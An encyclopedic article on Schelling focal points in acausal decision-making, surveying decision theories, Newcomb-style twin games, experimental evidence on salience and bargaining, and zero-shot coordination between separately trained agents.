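# Schelling Points in Acausal Decision-Making

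## What focal points and acausal decisions are

A focal point, or Schelling point, is an option that agents who cannot communicate expect one another to choose because it stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the idea in 1960 to explain how people coordinate without talking. Acausal decision-making, an idea from decision theory (the study of rational choice), means taking into account what one's choice implies about agents one cannot causally affect, such as an exact copy of oneself in a sealed room or a similar reasoner in a galaxy that no signal from Earth will ever reach. Some decision theorists hold that such agents can still coordinate. If they can, they face the same problem as two people who know they are to meet but not where. Many joint plans would work, but no one can propose one to the others.

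### Meeting without a message

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) asked people to imagine that they had to meet somebody in New York City. They had not been told where to meet, had no prior understanding with the other person and could not get in touch, and they knew that the other person was in the same position. He then gave them the date and asked them to guess the exact minute of the meeting. More than half picked the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone picked noon. Schelling called his sample unscientific and warned that the answer might reflect his respondents' location in New Haven, Connecticut. The American Economic Association's *Can Schelling's focal points help us understand high-stakes negotiations?* (2017) points out that New Yorkers who never use the station might well choose somewhere else.

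Prediction in such a problem is circular. I want to go where you will go, but you will go where you expect me to go, so I have to guess what you expect. Thinking more carefully about you does not solve this, because you are thinking just as carefully about me.

Another of Schelling's puzzles has the same structure with everything else stripped away. Two partners each name heads or tails, and both win a prize if they name the same one. With a prize of $10 each, the payoffs (yours first) are these:

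| | Partner names heads | Partner names tails |
|---|---|---|
| You name heads | $10, $10 | $0, $0 |
| You name tails | $0, $0 | $10, $10 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice. Both players choosing heads is one equilibrium here, and both choosing tails is another. (In a third, each player tosses a fair coin, and they win half the time.) Swapping the words "heads" and "tails" throughout the table leaves the payoffs unchanged, so the payoffs alone give no reason to favour heads over tails. The problem of working out which of several equilibria the players will reach is called equilibrium selection.

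When Schelling asked people to name heads or tails and try to match a partner, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails. Two random members of that group would match about three-quarters of the time, compared with half the time if they had chosen by tossing coins. The difference comes from salience, the property of standing out to a given reasoner regardless of the payoffs. Theorists have several competing explanations of salience.

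### Choosing against a copy

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe a version played by an agent and her perfect psychological twin. The two are in separate rooms, cannot communicate, and know that they reason the same way.

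| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 each | agent $0, twin $1,001,000 |
| Agent defects | agent $1,001,000, twin $0 | $1,000 each |

An agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) considers only what her act causes. Her act has no effect on the twin, so she assigns the same probability *p* to the twin cooperating whichever option she chooses. Cooperating is then worth 1,000,000*p* dollars. Defecting is worth 1,001,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*), which simplifies to 1,000,000*p* + 1,000. Defecting is worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is, so she defects. The twin does the same calculation, and each of them gets $1,000.

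Evidential decision theory (EDT) replaces the fixed probability with a conditional one. The agent asks what the twin is likely to do given that she cooperates, and given that she defects. If the twin is certain to match her, she expects $1,000,000 from cooperating and $1,000 from defecting, so she cooperates. If the twin instead matches her with probability *q*, whichever she chooses, her expected payoff in dollars is 1,000,000*q* from cooperating and 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*q* from defecting. Cooperating is therefore better whenever *q* exceeds 0.5005. At 99 per cent, she expects $990,000 from cooperating and $11,000 from defecting.

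Functional decision theory (FDT), Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal, also leads to cooperation, but by different reasoning. The agent treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best outcome. Her twin computes the same function, so if it outputs "defect", both defect. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the pair to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which must give the same answer to the same sum even though neither influences the other. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) gives a formal version. In it, the FDT agent computes the expected utility of intervening on her decision rule, whereas a CDT agent would intervene on the act, and the twin's choice is downstream of the rule. FDT's definition needs something like a formal theory of logical causality, which would explain how one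 computation depends on another. The lack of such a theory is a gap in FDT, and it becomes a bigger problem the less the other agent resembles a copy.

EDT and FDT agree on what to do against the copy, but they can disagree when a correlation has nothing to do with anyone's reasoning. In the standard example, a lesion makes people both love smoking and develop cancer, though smoking itself is harmless. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an EDT agent would refrain, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion, while an FDT agent would smoke. Defenders of EDT reply that someone who already knows she craves smoking learns nothing more about the lesion by smoking.

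Many philosophers think that both are wrong. The main evidence of this is their answers to Newcomb's problem, which David Lewis showed in 1979 has the same structure as the dilemma with a twin. A reliable predictor offers an agent a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she foresaw that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind. A CDT agent takes both boxes, because the choice cannot change what is already in them. Of the 1,071 philosophers who answered the question in 2020, 39 per cent accepted or leaned towards taking both boxes and 31 per cent towards taking one, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. Among 48 decision theorists, 73 per cent favoured taking both and 21 per cent favoured taking one, according to the breakdown in *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*.

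Supporters of CDT grant that people who take one box end up richer, but they answer that the game rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares object that the predictor responds only to what the agent will do, not to how she decides, so anyone can collect the million by predictably taking one box. Playing these games will not settle the dispute, because if a cooperator wins $1,000,000 against her copy, supporters of CDT can still say that the copy would have cooperated anyway and that she gave up an extra $1,000 by cooperating.

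The case for cooperation between worlds therefore depends on rejecting CDT, which most specialists do not do. Focal points themselves don't require rejecting it. A CDT agent can play Schelling's matching game, because she gains by naming whatever she expects her partner to name. But she won't give anything up to benefit agents who can never respond to it, so for her there is no bargain between worlds whose terms a focal point might settle.

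### From copies to similar reasoners

Nobody has an exact copy to play against, so the argument must extend to agents who are only similar. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter extended it in 1983 with superrationality, the principle that equally rational players in a symmetric game should choose as if all of them will choose alike. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) builds on this idea and illustrates it with a game for twenty players who cannot communicate. Each player can cooperate, which gives each of the other nineteen $2, or defect and keep $5. Everyone gets $38 if all cooperate and $5 if all defect, while a lone defector gets $43.

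Cooperating costs a player $5. It pays, in the evidential sense, if it raises her estimate of each other player's chance of cooperating by more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. Strangers would have to be quite alike for that to happen, and when Hofstadter tried a game of this type on his friends and colleagues, fourteen defected and six cooperated. But the threshold falls as the number of players grows. With a billion other players, a tiny correlation with each would be enough. Oesterheld therefore thinks that superrationality matters little between people on Earth, who are few, can usually talk, and have better evidence about one another than their own choices provide. He applies it instead to a universe with enormous numbers of agents who are out of contact with each other.

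Evidence about what the other players will do can undermine the argument for cooperating. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who reads the players' postcards, predicts their replies almost perfectly, and tells one player that eighteen of the other nineteen will defect. She can no longer learn anything new about their choices from her own, so she has no evidential reason left to cooperate. If every player hears such a report, cooperation collapses, even though each report was accurate.

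Updateless decision theory is a response to cases like this. An updateless agent follows the policy she would have committed to before learning the facts of her situation. The usual illustration is a bet with a perfect predictor who tosses a coin. On tails, he asks the agent for $100. On heads, he pays her $10,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid on tails. If the coin lands tails, an agent who reasons from what she now knows keeps her money. The updateless agent pays, because before the toss the policy of paying had an expected value of half of $10,000 minus half of $100, or $4,950. In the postal worker's game she would likewise cooperate despite the report, provided she regards her policy as correlated with the others' policies.

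*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* shows that choosing a policy in advance does not by itself yield cooperation with a twin, because on an ordinary physical picture of causation the agent's policy does not causally affect the twin's. A causal decision theorist who expects to be copied tomorrow has good reason to commit to cooperating tonight, since the commitment will cause her copies to cooperate. She has no such reason if the other agents already exist and do not descend from her. Updatelessness keeps an agent from abandoning an acausal argument when she learns inconvenient information, but the argument still requires an evidential or logical link between her and the other agents.

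### Where the other agents might be

The "other worlds" of this literature may be regions of our own universe too far away for light to pass between them and us. If space is infinite, some of those regions presumably contain reasoners much like us. Measurements show that space is almost exactly flat. Nguyen and Aldred write in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* that, on one simple way of assigning prior probabilities, this leaves a finite and an infinite universe about equally likely. Eternal inflation, a theory in cosmology, adds universes with their own physical constants.

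Other worlds may also mean the branches of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch. Oesterheld cites informal polls in which between 10 and 50 per cent of physicists accepted this interpretation. On the most speculative reading, other worlds include merely possible ones. Modal realists hold that every possible world exists just as ours does. Oesterheld describes this view as controversial, and physicists rarely discuss it. If modal realism is true, everything possible happens somewhere whatever one does, so it is hard to see how one act could be better than another.

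Acausal cooperation benefits only agents who care about what happens in places they will never reach, so an agent who cares only about her own surroundings can ignore it.

### Trade, similarity and threats

In acausal trade, agents who cannot interact benefit each other by acting on predictions of each other. One agent does something the other values because it predicts that the other will return the favour, and would not do so otherwise. Each needs a model of its partner, perhaps a simulation or a copy of the partner's source code. This could lead to an infinite regress, because to predict you I must predict your prediction of me. Logicians have shown that programs able to read one another's code can sometimes avoid the regress. Such prediction is still very difficult, so writers on acausal trade usually have superintelligent machines in mind.

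Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) means cooperating with distant agents because one's own cooperation is evidence that similar agents cooperate too. It is superrationality on the scale of a universe. ECL relies on the agents' similarity, so they don't need to model and predict each other as they do in acausal trade, though Oesterheld classes superrationality as a special case of acausal trade in which the correlation already exists. The agent I help need not be the one who helps me, since my decision may be evidence about a third party who can.

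Nguyen and Aldred consider a million agents, of whom 10,000 share your values. Each agent can take $1 for its own values or have $3 split evenly among everyone's values. Suppose your choice makes each agent who shares your values 0.2 percentage points more likely to choose the same way, and each other agent 0.1 points more likely. Taking the dollar then yields about $21 for your values in expectation, nearly all of it from like-minded agents who also take theirs. Sharing yields about $30, nearly all of it from agents with other values. But taking the dollar would come out ahead if your influence on agents with other values were below roughly 0.07 points, and Nguyen and Aldred concede that the ratio between the two kinds of influence is highly contested.

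The reasoning that allows trade without contact seems to allow coercion without contact too. An acausal threat is a policy of harming a target, or copies of it, unless the target complies. The target learns of the policy only by reasoning, as in the Roko's basilisk thought experiment.

A twin in the prisoner's dilemma has two options, and once she has decided to cooperate, she knows what to do. Agents in different worlds have different options and values, none of their options is labelled "cooperate", and there may be a great many ways to divide the gains. They have to converge on one of those ways without communicating, much like the two people in New York. The target of an acausal threat also has too many possibilities to consider, because it can imagine any number of threateners with incompatible demands. Can such agents use focal points to choose a joint plan, and can a target use them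 to work out which threats, if any, matter?

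## What makes an option focal

Economists distinguish several kinds of salience, because an option that stands out to one person may not help her meet another. *Choosing in a Large World* (Larrouy and Lecouteux, 2018) illustrates this with two people who have to meet in Paris at noon. One of them, a Parisian, may think at once of the restaurant near her office where she usually has lunch. The restaurant has primary salience for her because it comes to her own mind. If the other person is a colleague who often eats there with her, she can go there. If she knows only that the other person lives in Paris, she should ask what would come to a Parisian's mind, and the paper suggests Châtelet–Les Halles, the main hub for commuter trains. The station has secondary salience for her because she expects it to come to the other person's mind. If the other person could be a tourist, the Eiffel Tower is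 safer, although it doesn't stand out much to Parisians.

In *The Nature of Salience*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) looked for a further kind of salience, which they called Schelling salience. An option has it if the players would reach that option by following a rule that works well for coordinating, even if it isn't the first option that comes to anyone's mind. Someone asked to name a positive whole number may first think of 7, or of her house number. But she can see that "name the smallest one" has a single answer, while "name your favourite" may have as many answers as there are players.

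Mehta and colleagues put the same questions to two groups. One group could answer however they liked, while people in the other earned money if they gave the same answer as an anonymous partner. The American Economic Association recounts that many people in the first group gave their birth year when asked to name a year, and their home town when asked for an English city. No single year got more than 8 per cent of that group's answers. In the second group, 61 per cent wrote 1990, the year of the experiment, and most people chose London.

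The kinds of salience sometimes favour the same option. Of the people answering freely, 76 per cent chose heads, as did 87 per cent of those trying to match. With colours, the kinds of salience favoured different options. Blue was the most popular colour among people answering freely, at 39 per cent, but 59 per cent of those trying to match wrote red. A player who correctly predicted the most popular free choice and copied it would have written blue. The people trying to match were therefore either bad at predicting what others would pick freely or doing something other than predicting it.

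### Predicting what a partner would pick

The two main explanations of focal points differ in how they describe the players' reasoning. In level-k theory, players vary in how many steps of reasoning they take. A level-0 player picks whatever stands out to her, without thinking about her partner. A level-1 player assumes her partner is at level 0 and picks what she thinks stands out to him. A level-2 player assumes her partner is at level 1, and so on. Cognitive hierarchy theory is similar, but each player expects partners at a mix of levels below her own.

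In a pure matching game, reasoning beyond level 1 doesn't change the choice. If a level-1 player names heads because she thinks a level-0 partner would, a level-2 player names heads to match her, and so do players at every higher level. Coordination then depends on the players having similar beliefs about what an unreflective person would pick. The theory uses only ordinary individual rationality, since each player does what is best for herself given what she expects. It also avoids circular mutual prediction, because the reasoning ends after a few steps at a level-0 player, who isn't predicting anyone.

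Critics object to how level-k theory ends the regress of players reasoning about each other. Each player has to believe that her partner reasons less deeply than she does, and two players can't both be right about that. Level-0 players may exist only in other players' imaginations. The theory also doesn't explain what a level-0 player would pick, so anyone applying it has to find that out separately. And it has trouble explaining answers like red, which few people pick for themselves but many pick when they want to match a partner.

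### Asking what we should do

The game Hi-Lo shows why some theorists want a different kind of reasoning. Two players each choose Hi or Lo. If both choose Hi they get $10 each, if both choose Lo they get $1 each, and otherwise they get nothing. Almost everyone chooses Hi. But a player can conclude only that she should choose Hi if her partner chooses Hi, and Lo if he chooses Lo, so the reasoning is circular again. *Unwritten rules* (Misyak, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2014) points out that caring about the partner's winnings doesn't break the circle, because a generous player also needs to know what he will do.

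Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed the theory of team reasoning. *Testing team reasoning* explains that a player who identifies with the group asks "What should we do?" rather than "What should I do?" She finds the plan that would be best for the pair if both players followed it, and does her part in it. In Hi-Lo, that plan is for both to choose Hi. In a matching game with colours, she compares rules for choosing a colour. If each player named a favourite, they would often fail to match, so she looks for a rule that would make them match more often.

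Team reasoning and level-k theory sometimes make opposite predictions. Suppose two players each choose one of three boxes, two worth $10 and one worth $9, and each player gets the value of the chosen box only if they choose the same one. They can't tell the two $10 boxes apart. A team reasoner chooses the $9 box, because if both players choose it they always match and get $9 each, whereas if both choose a $10 box they match half the time and expect $5 each. A level-1 player expects her partner to choose at random, so she has a one-in-three chance of matching on any box. She chooses a $10 box because she expects about $3.33 from it and $3 from the $9 box. A level-2 player expects her partner to choose a $10 box, so she chooses one too.

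In *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games* (2017), Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden studied games like this one, with two interchangeable equilibria and a third that was best for the team. People reasoned as a team more readily when the third equilibrium also gave the players more equal payoffs than the others. They did so less readily when both players would have preferred either of the other equilibria, as with the $9 box, apparently because people find it hard to pass over $10 even when they can't tell which $10 box to aim for.

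Team reasoning has critics too. Standard game theory recognises only individual agents, so a theory in which groups ask questions and form plans must explain when and why people identify with a group. A player who identifies with the group still takes a risk, because her partner may be reasoning as an individual. *Focal Points Revisited* (2017) describes a "less exotic" explanation for much of the evidence, in which each player assumes that the partner chooses at random and responds as well as she can. In Hi-Lo, this gives Hi an expected payoff of $5 and Lo 50 cents. But it can't explain why people choose heads, because heads and tails are equally good against a partner who chooses at random.

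Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2008), in *Explaining Focal Points*, tested cognitive hierarchy theory with two experiments, one in Amsterdam and one in Nottingham. Each used fourteen questions with a list of possible answers. Some participants picked an answer, others guessed what another participant had picked, and others tried to choose the same answer as another participant. The picks measured primary salience and the guesses secondary salience. If the theory is right, people trying to coordinate should choose the answer that the guessers expect. If they choose something else and match more often, they are probably using a rule.

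The two could differ when the options are three sports cars and a family saloon. Hardly anyone would pick the saloon as their favourite or guess that someone else would. But it is the only car of its kind on the list, so two people who want to match might well choose it.

The Amsterdam experiment gave strong support to team reasoning, and the Nottingham experiment supported cognitive hierarchy theory. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) reused the questions to compare language models with people, and classified the human answers by type. In Amsterdam, people picking and guessing leaned towards options at the extremes, while people coordinating leaned towards odd ones out and did better. From the experiments and questionnaires, Bardsley and colleagues concluded that people reason differently in different contexts. This makes the focal point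 of an unfamiliar game hard to predict, because the two kinds of reasoning can lead to different answers and it isn't clear in advance which kind the players will use.

### Whether salience gives anyone a reason

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert raised a more basic objection in 1989, arguing that salience alone gives a rational agent no reason to choose an option. Suppose heads stands out, we both know it does, and we each know the other knows. Each of us has a reason to name heads if we expect the other to. But neither of us can infer that the other will name heads just because it stands out, so neither has a reason to name it. More layers of knowledge about what stands out don't help, because none of it is knowledge about what anyone will do.

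The argument also needs the premise that people tend to choose what stands out. Given that premise, I expect you to name heads because people usually do, so I name it too. But the premise is a fact about how people behave and doesn't follow from their being rational, so I can't use it if I know only that you are rational. *Rational coordination with no communication or conventions* (Goranko, Kuusisto and Rönnholm, 2017) reaches a similar conclusion about players who can use only the structure of the game. They can solve some coordination games, but they cannot agree on a meeting place in a city.

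Level-k theory supplies the missing premise by assuming that level-0 players pick what stands out. A defender of team reasoning can say that "choose what stands out" is a good rule for the pair, so each player should follow it. But "choose what stands out least" would work equally well if both players could identify the same least noticeable option. In a game with two options they always can, provided they agree on which one stands out more. The team reasoner who prefers the first rule seems to rely on it being more obvious, so Gilbert can again ask why obviousness should count.

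Larrouy and Lecouteux accept that following focal points still lacks a foundation in Bayesian game theory, which treats players as maximising expected utility given their beliefs about each other. They object that the theory assumes the beliefs it ought to explain. Their proposal draws on mindshaping, the idea that people who share conventions, routines and institutions come to perceive situations alike. For example, Parisians expect one another at Châtelet because Parisians have often met there. On this view, a player's first impression of what stands out gives her a prior belief about what others in her community will choose, and she can then reason from that prior in the ordinary way.

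This seems a good answer to Gilbert's objection for Parisians. It doesn't answer the objection for agents who know only that they are both rational, because they have no community and no record of past meetings. Using a focal point with a distant agent therefore requires some evidence that the agent can work out what is salient and that it is disposed to follow it.

### Noticing the same things

Even people who tend to choose what stands out will fail to coordinate if they notice different things. Bacharach's variable frame theory, introduced in 1993, takes this into account. A frame is the set of features an agent can use to describe its options and tell them apart. Someone who doesn't notice that one playing card has a bent corner can't choose it for being bent, although she may pick it by chance.

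Two players win a prize if they choose the same bottle from a shelf of twenty. Two of the bottles are green and the rest are brown, and one of the brown bottles has a faint scratch. Suppose that 90 per cent of people notice the colours, 30 per cent notice the scratch, and noticing one doesn't affect the chance of noticing the other. Players who notice neither can't tell the bottles apart, so they can only choose at random.

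A player who notices both features can choose either the scratched bottle or one of the two green ones. If she chooses the scratched bottle, and her partner does the same whenever he notices the scratch, they match with probability 0.3. If she chooses green, she has to pick arbitrarily, because she can't tell the two green bottles apart. If her partner goes by colour whenever he notices it, the probability that he does so and takes the same green bottle is 0.9/2, or 0.45. She should therefore choose a green bottle, even though only the scratched one is unique.

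In general, if people notice a feature with probability *v* and *m* objects share it, choosing by that feature produces a match with probability about *v*/*m*. The figure is approximate because a partner who has noticed neither feature may still take the right bottle by luck, which adds about a third of a percentage point to both totals with these twenty bottles.

| How the players choose | Chance of noticing, *v* | Objects sharing the feature, *m* | Chance of a match, about *v*/*m* |
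|---|---|---|---|
| By colour, with one green bottle | 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 |
| By colour, with two green bottles | 0.9 | 2 | 0.45 |
| By the scratch | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 |
| By colour, with four green bottles | 0.9 | 4 | 0.225 |

A focal option needs a good combination of being rare and being easy to notice. Suppose people are trying to choose the same bottle from a group in which some are green and one is scratched. If only one bottle is green, it is clearly the focal choice. If four are green, the scratched bottle is focal instead. If two are green, the scratched bottle is focal only if more than 45 per cent of people notice the scratch.

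The formula takes *v* as given, but the player has to estimate it, and her own frame is a poor guide. If she has seen the scratch, she may find it hard to believe that seven people in ten would miss it. A player who missed it can't consider that her partner might be choosing by it, because she doesn't know it exists.

Variable frame theory fits well with team reasoning. A team reasoner compares rules, and her frame determines which rules she can consider. She can consider "choose a green bottle" only if she has noticed the colours. The theory doesn't remove Gilbert's objection, since each player still has to expect the other to follow the best available rule. But it does make precise one condition for a focal point to work: the players' frames must share a feature that singles out one option or very few. If the other player has no chance of noticing a feature, *v* is zero and the feature's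 rarity doesn't help.

Players who notice the same label may still respond to it differently. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) describes a 2014 experiment in which Matthew Jackson and Yiqing Xing tested this with participants from India and the United States. Players chose between purple, orange and green. Matching on purple favoured one player, matching on orange favoured the other, and matching on green gave both the same amount. When the experimenters made one of the unequal colours stand out, Indian participants were more likely than Americans to follow the prompt. Americans responded more strongly when the experimenters drew attention to green.

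### When the players want different things

In Schelling's matching games, either heads or tails would suit both players. He thought focal points would also work when the players preferred different outcomes. For example, two army commanders who want to avoid a battle might both stop at a river because there is nowhere else that each can expect the other to stop. If the river leaves one commander with less land, that commander has to accept it or fight.

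*The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) tested this idea in a game where two players tried to choose the same option, X or Y. When every match paid both players $5, 76 per cent chose X, so two players drawn at random would match 64 per cent of the time. The experimenters then slightly raised one player's prize for matching on X and the other player's prize for matching on Y, and left the remaining prizes at $5.

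| Larger prize | Smaller prize | Players choosing X | Expected rate of matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $5 | 76% | 64% |
| $5.10 | $5 | 52% | 38% |
| $6 | $5 | 48% | 46% |
| $10 | $5 | 48% | 47% |

A ten-cent difference in payoffs was enough to destroy the focal point. Players coordinated less often than they would have by tossing coins, and less often than they did with a $5 difference. This happened because the players who stood to gain an extra ten cents from X were less likely to choose it than the other players were. With larger differences, most players on both sides chose the option that paid them more.

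Crawford and colleagues suggest a level-k explanation. Suppose a player expects an unreflective partner to go for his own larger prize 52 per cent of the time. Giving way to him for the smaller prize of $5 then has an expected value of $2.60, while holding out for her own larger prize of $5.10 has an expected value of about $2.45. So she gives way. Her partner reasons the same way and also gives way, so they fail to coordinate. When the larger prize is $6, holding out has an expected value of $2.88, so both hold out and again fail to coordinate. The players consider only the prizes, so the label X plays no part in their reasoning.

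Melanie Parravano and Odile Poulsen repeated the experiment with different stakes and published the results in 2015. Tripling the prizes made people more likely to choose the salient option when their interests coincided, but not when their interests conflicted.

Later experiments found that labels could keep some of their power if the game looked more like real bargaining. Isoni and Sugden, with Anders Poulsen and Kei Tsutsui, devised a "bargaining table" in 2013. It is a grid with a base for each player and discs worth money scattered across it. Each player separately claims discs and keeps what she has claimed, unless both claim the same disc, in which case both get nothing. The position of the discs doesn't affect the rules, but it suggests a division in which each player takes whatever is closer to her base. Isoni and colleagues report the share of the available money that players could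 expect to win, with and without this clue, in games with two discs:

| Values of the two discs | Each player has a closer disc | Positions favour neither player |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84.4% | 46.7% |
| 6 and 5 | 64.8% | 48.6% |
| 8 and 3 | 51.4% | 45.7% |
| 10 and 1 | 36.9% | 35.0% |

The ten-cent result doesn't hold in general. With discs worth 6 and 5, more than three-quarters of the players on each side claimed the closer disc, even when it was worth less to them. Closeness had less effect as the gap in value grew, and no significant effect with discs worth 10 and 1. In a 2019 experiment by Stefania Sitzia and Jiwei Zheng, teams of two chose the focal option somewhat more often than individuals did, especially when the payoff difference was small.

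These results leave open whether inequality or conflict of interest causes the trouble. A player might refuse a focal point because she resents getting less or because she hopes for the other outcome. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng separated the two with the pizza night game, in which a wife and husband have to meet at one of two pizza restaurants. She will enjoy the meal more than he will at either restaurant, and neither cares which one it is, so their payoffs are unequal but their interests don't conflict. Players found the focal point less often than when payoffs were equal, but more often than in games with a conflict, even when one player received 17 and the other only 4. Inequality and conflict of interest both make coordination harder, and conflict has the larger effect.

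Focal points based on labels therefore work only if the players have largely common interests as well as overlapping frames. The interests don't have to be identical, as the discs worth 6 and 5 show, but what each player could gain by holding out for the other outcome has to be small compared with what both would lose by failing to coordinate. Even when it is small, players sometimes fail to coordinate.

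Isoni and colleagues conclude that when players prefer different agreements, clues that single out a player seem to work better than clues that single out an option. They suggest that this may be because a clue about the player directly identifies who should get more. In a 1993 experiment by Russell Cooper and three colleagues, one agreement gave 600 points to the first player and 200 to the second, and the other reversed the amounts. The players reached the first player's preferred agreement in 19 per cent of cases. When the first player could also quit for 100 points each, less than she would get from either agreement, the figure rose to 63 per cent. It was 62 per cent when she moved first, even though the second player couldn't see what she had done.

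Payoffs can also be focal, and when people divide money, an equal split usually stands out more than any label. In a 1992 experiment, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden dealt four cards each to pairs of players who could earn £10 by pooling four aces. To divide the money, each player separately demanded a share. When each player held two aces, 95 per cent demanded £5. When one held three aces and the other held one, a split in proportion to their aces would have been £7.50 to £2.50, but about half of the players still demanded £5. Of those with three aces, 12 per cent demanded £7.50 and 24 per cent demanded £6, apparently as a compromise between the equal and proportional splits. Experiments like this can't easily show that people choose equality because it is focal, since they may choose it because they think it is fair.

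Equality may also have more than one meaning. Alvin Roth and his colleagues had pairs of players bargain over 100 lottery tickets, with a different prize for each player. Suppose my prize is $20 and yours is $5. We could take 50 tickets each, or I could take 20 and you 80, so that we each expect to win $4. Pairs tended to split the tickets equally when each player knew only her own prize, and to equalise expected winnings when both knew both prizes. In a later version, the outcome depended on whether the player with the smaller prize knew about the larger one. A principle such as "divide equally" may therefore be focal without settling the division, if the players still have to agree on what to divide equally.

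These clues matter less when players can talk, but they still matter. When Isoni's group gave players at the bargaining table 90 seconds to make and withdraw claims, the players tried first to leave no money unclaimed and then to keep the shares as equal as possible. The position of the discs affected only who got the larger share when the money couldn't be divided equally. In one lopsided layout, according to the American Economic Association, the player on the favoured side earned 10 per cent more on average over 72 matches.

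Misyak and colleagues think that people who can't talk often work out what they would have agreed to if they had been able to negotiate. In this theory, called virtual bargaining, each player does her part of the agreement if it is obvious to both. People with opposed interests can also strike bargains, so the theory might extend tacit coordination to players who don't share a goal. For example, if a lazy despot and his servant have to move a table, both know that the servant will walk round to the far end. However, the formal version of the theory uses only the payoffs, so each player has to know what the other stands to gain.

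An experiment published in 2019 by Isoni, Poulsen, Sugden and Tsutsui found no sign that players coordinate more easily when they don't know each other's payoffs, even though they can't be sure that they disagree. Each disc could be worth different amounts to the two players. Players who knew only what the discs were worth to themselves claimed the closer disc less often than players who knew for certain that their interests conflicted. Players who didn't know which disc was worth more to either of them still claimed the closer one less often than players in an equivalent game with no conflict.

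## Why similar reasoning does not settle what to do

The players in these experiments were strangers who had to guess how their partners would think. Two agents who know they reason identically have less to guess. If they are exact copies facing the same choice, they will make the same pick, so they seem to have no use for a focal point.

In some games, exact copies can coordinate without a Schelling point. Suppose two copies are in separate rooms, each with four doors numbered 1 to 4. Each number leads to a different garden, and doors with the same number lead to the same garden. Both copies win a prize if they come out in the same garden. They compute the same function on the same input, so if one chooses door 3, the other does too, even though nothing about door 3 stands out. They only have to avoid choosing at random, because if each rolled her own four-sided die, they would meet only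 one time in four.

### The same answer can be a different door

Now suppose someone numbers the doors in each room separately, in a random order. Both copies still choose door 3, but the second copy's door 3 is equally likely to lead to any of the four gardens, so the chance that they meet is 1/4. Any other rule for choosing a number gives the same chance, as does choosing at random. The copies' choices of number are still perfectly correlated, but the prize depends on the garden.

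If one door in each room is red, and both red doors lead to the same garden, the copies can always meet by following the rule "take the red door". So even exact copies need a focal point when their labels don't correspond. Agents in different worlds are usually in this position, because they share no list of plans in which "plan 3" means the same thing to each.

Machine-learning researchers face a version of this problem when they train agents separately and want them to cooperate the first time they meet. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) formalizes the problem. The players agree on a learning algorithm, but each receives the problem with the names of its actions, observations and states shuffled. In one example, a larger version of the game with the $9 box, two agents choose among ten levers and score only if they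 pull the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1, and the tenth gives 0.9. Picking at random among the nine gives an expected reward of only about 0.11, so both agents should again choose the option they can tell apart from the rest. An algorithm called other-play, which Hu and colleagues proposed in 2020, finds this solution by training agents to do well however their partners' interchangeable options are shuffled.

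Payoffs don't always single out a solution. Treutlein and colleagues describe a two-round game in which two players each choose one of two levers, gaining a point each time they match and losing one each time they don't. They can only choose at random in the first round, after which they see each other's choice. If they matched, they can match again by both repeating their choice or by both switching. Each rule gives an average total score of 0.5 if both players follow it. If one repeats and the other switches, the average is −0.5. The training method other-play treats the two rules as equally good, and agents from separate training runs learned different ones.

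The researchers solved this with a tie-breaker, a fixed neural network with random weights that scored every candidate policy. Agents who used the same network were almost always compatible. But Treutlein and colleagues consider this solution unsatisfactory because using the same network amounts to an agreement made in advance. They suggest that players might instead rely on a shared natural bias, such as a preference for simplicity, which would favour repeating over switching. Such a bias is a focal point for policies, and it works only if the players find the same policy simple.

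*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) instead gives the agents a signal based on what they both attend to during the game. This can help them coordinate when the game's structure doesn't, but agents in different worlds have nothing they can both attend to.

### When copies need different roles

Copies can also fail when their labels are identical, because some games reward them for doing different things. Suppose each of two copies can claim the better of two roles or yield it to the other. If exactly one yields, the claimer gets 2 and the yielder gets 1. If they make the same choice, both get nothing.

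| | Second copy claims | Second copy yields |
|---|---|---|
| First copy claims | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| First copy yields | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

If the copies don't randomise, they do the same thing and get nothing. Suppose each claims with probability *p*, using her own dice. A copy gets 2 when she claims and the other yields, and 1 when she yields and the other claims. Each case has probability *p*(1 − *p*), so her expected payoff is 3*p*(1 − *p*), which reaches a maximum of only 0.75 when *p* is one half.

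Now suppose one room has blue walls and the other white, and both copies know this. If they follow the rule "whoever is in the blue room claims", one gets 2 and the other gets 1. Even the copy who yields gets more than the 0.75 she would expect from randomising. She also has no reason to break the rule once she expects the other copy to follow it, since she would get nothing if both claimed.

A copy that considers only what to do in its own room may never find such a rule. *UDT1.01* makes this criticism of the earliest version of updateless decision theory, in which an agent considers changing only its own move and so acts as if its choice were independent of everyone else's. McAllister (2011) describes a later version, UDT1.1, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. The agent at first ignores its own observation and calculates the expected utility of every possible mapping from observations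 to actions. It chooses the best mapping, then looks up the action for what it has actually observed.

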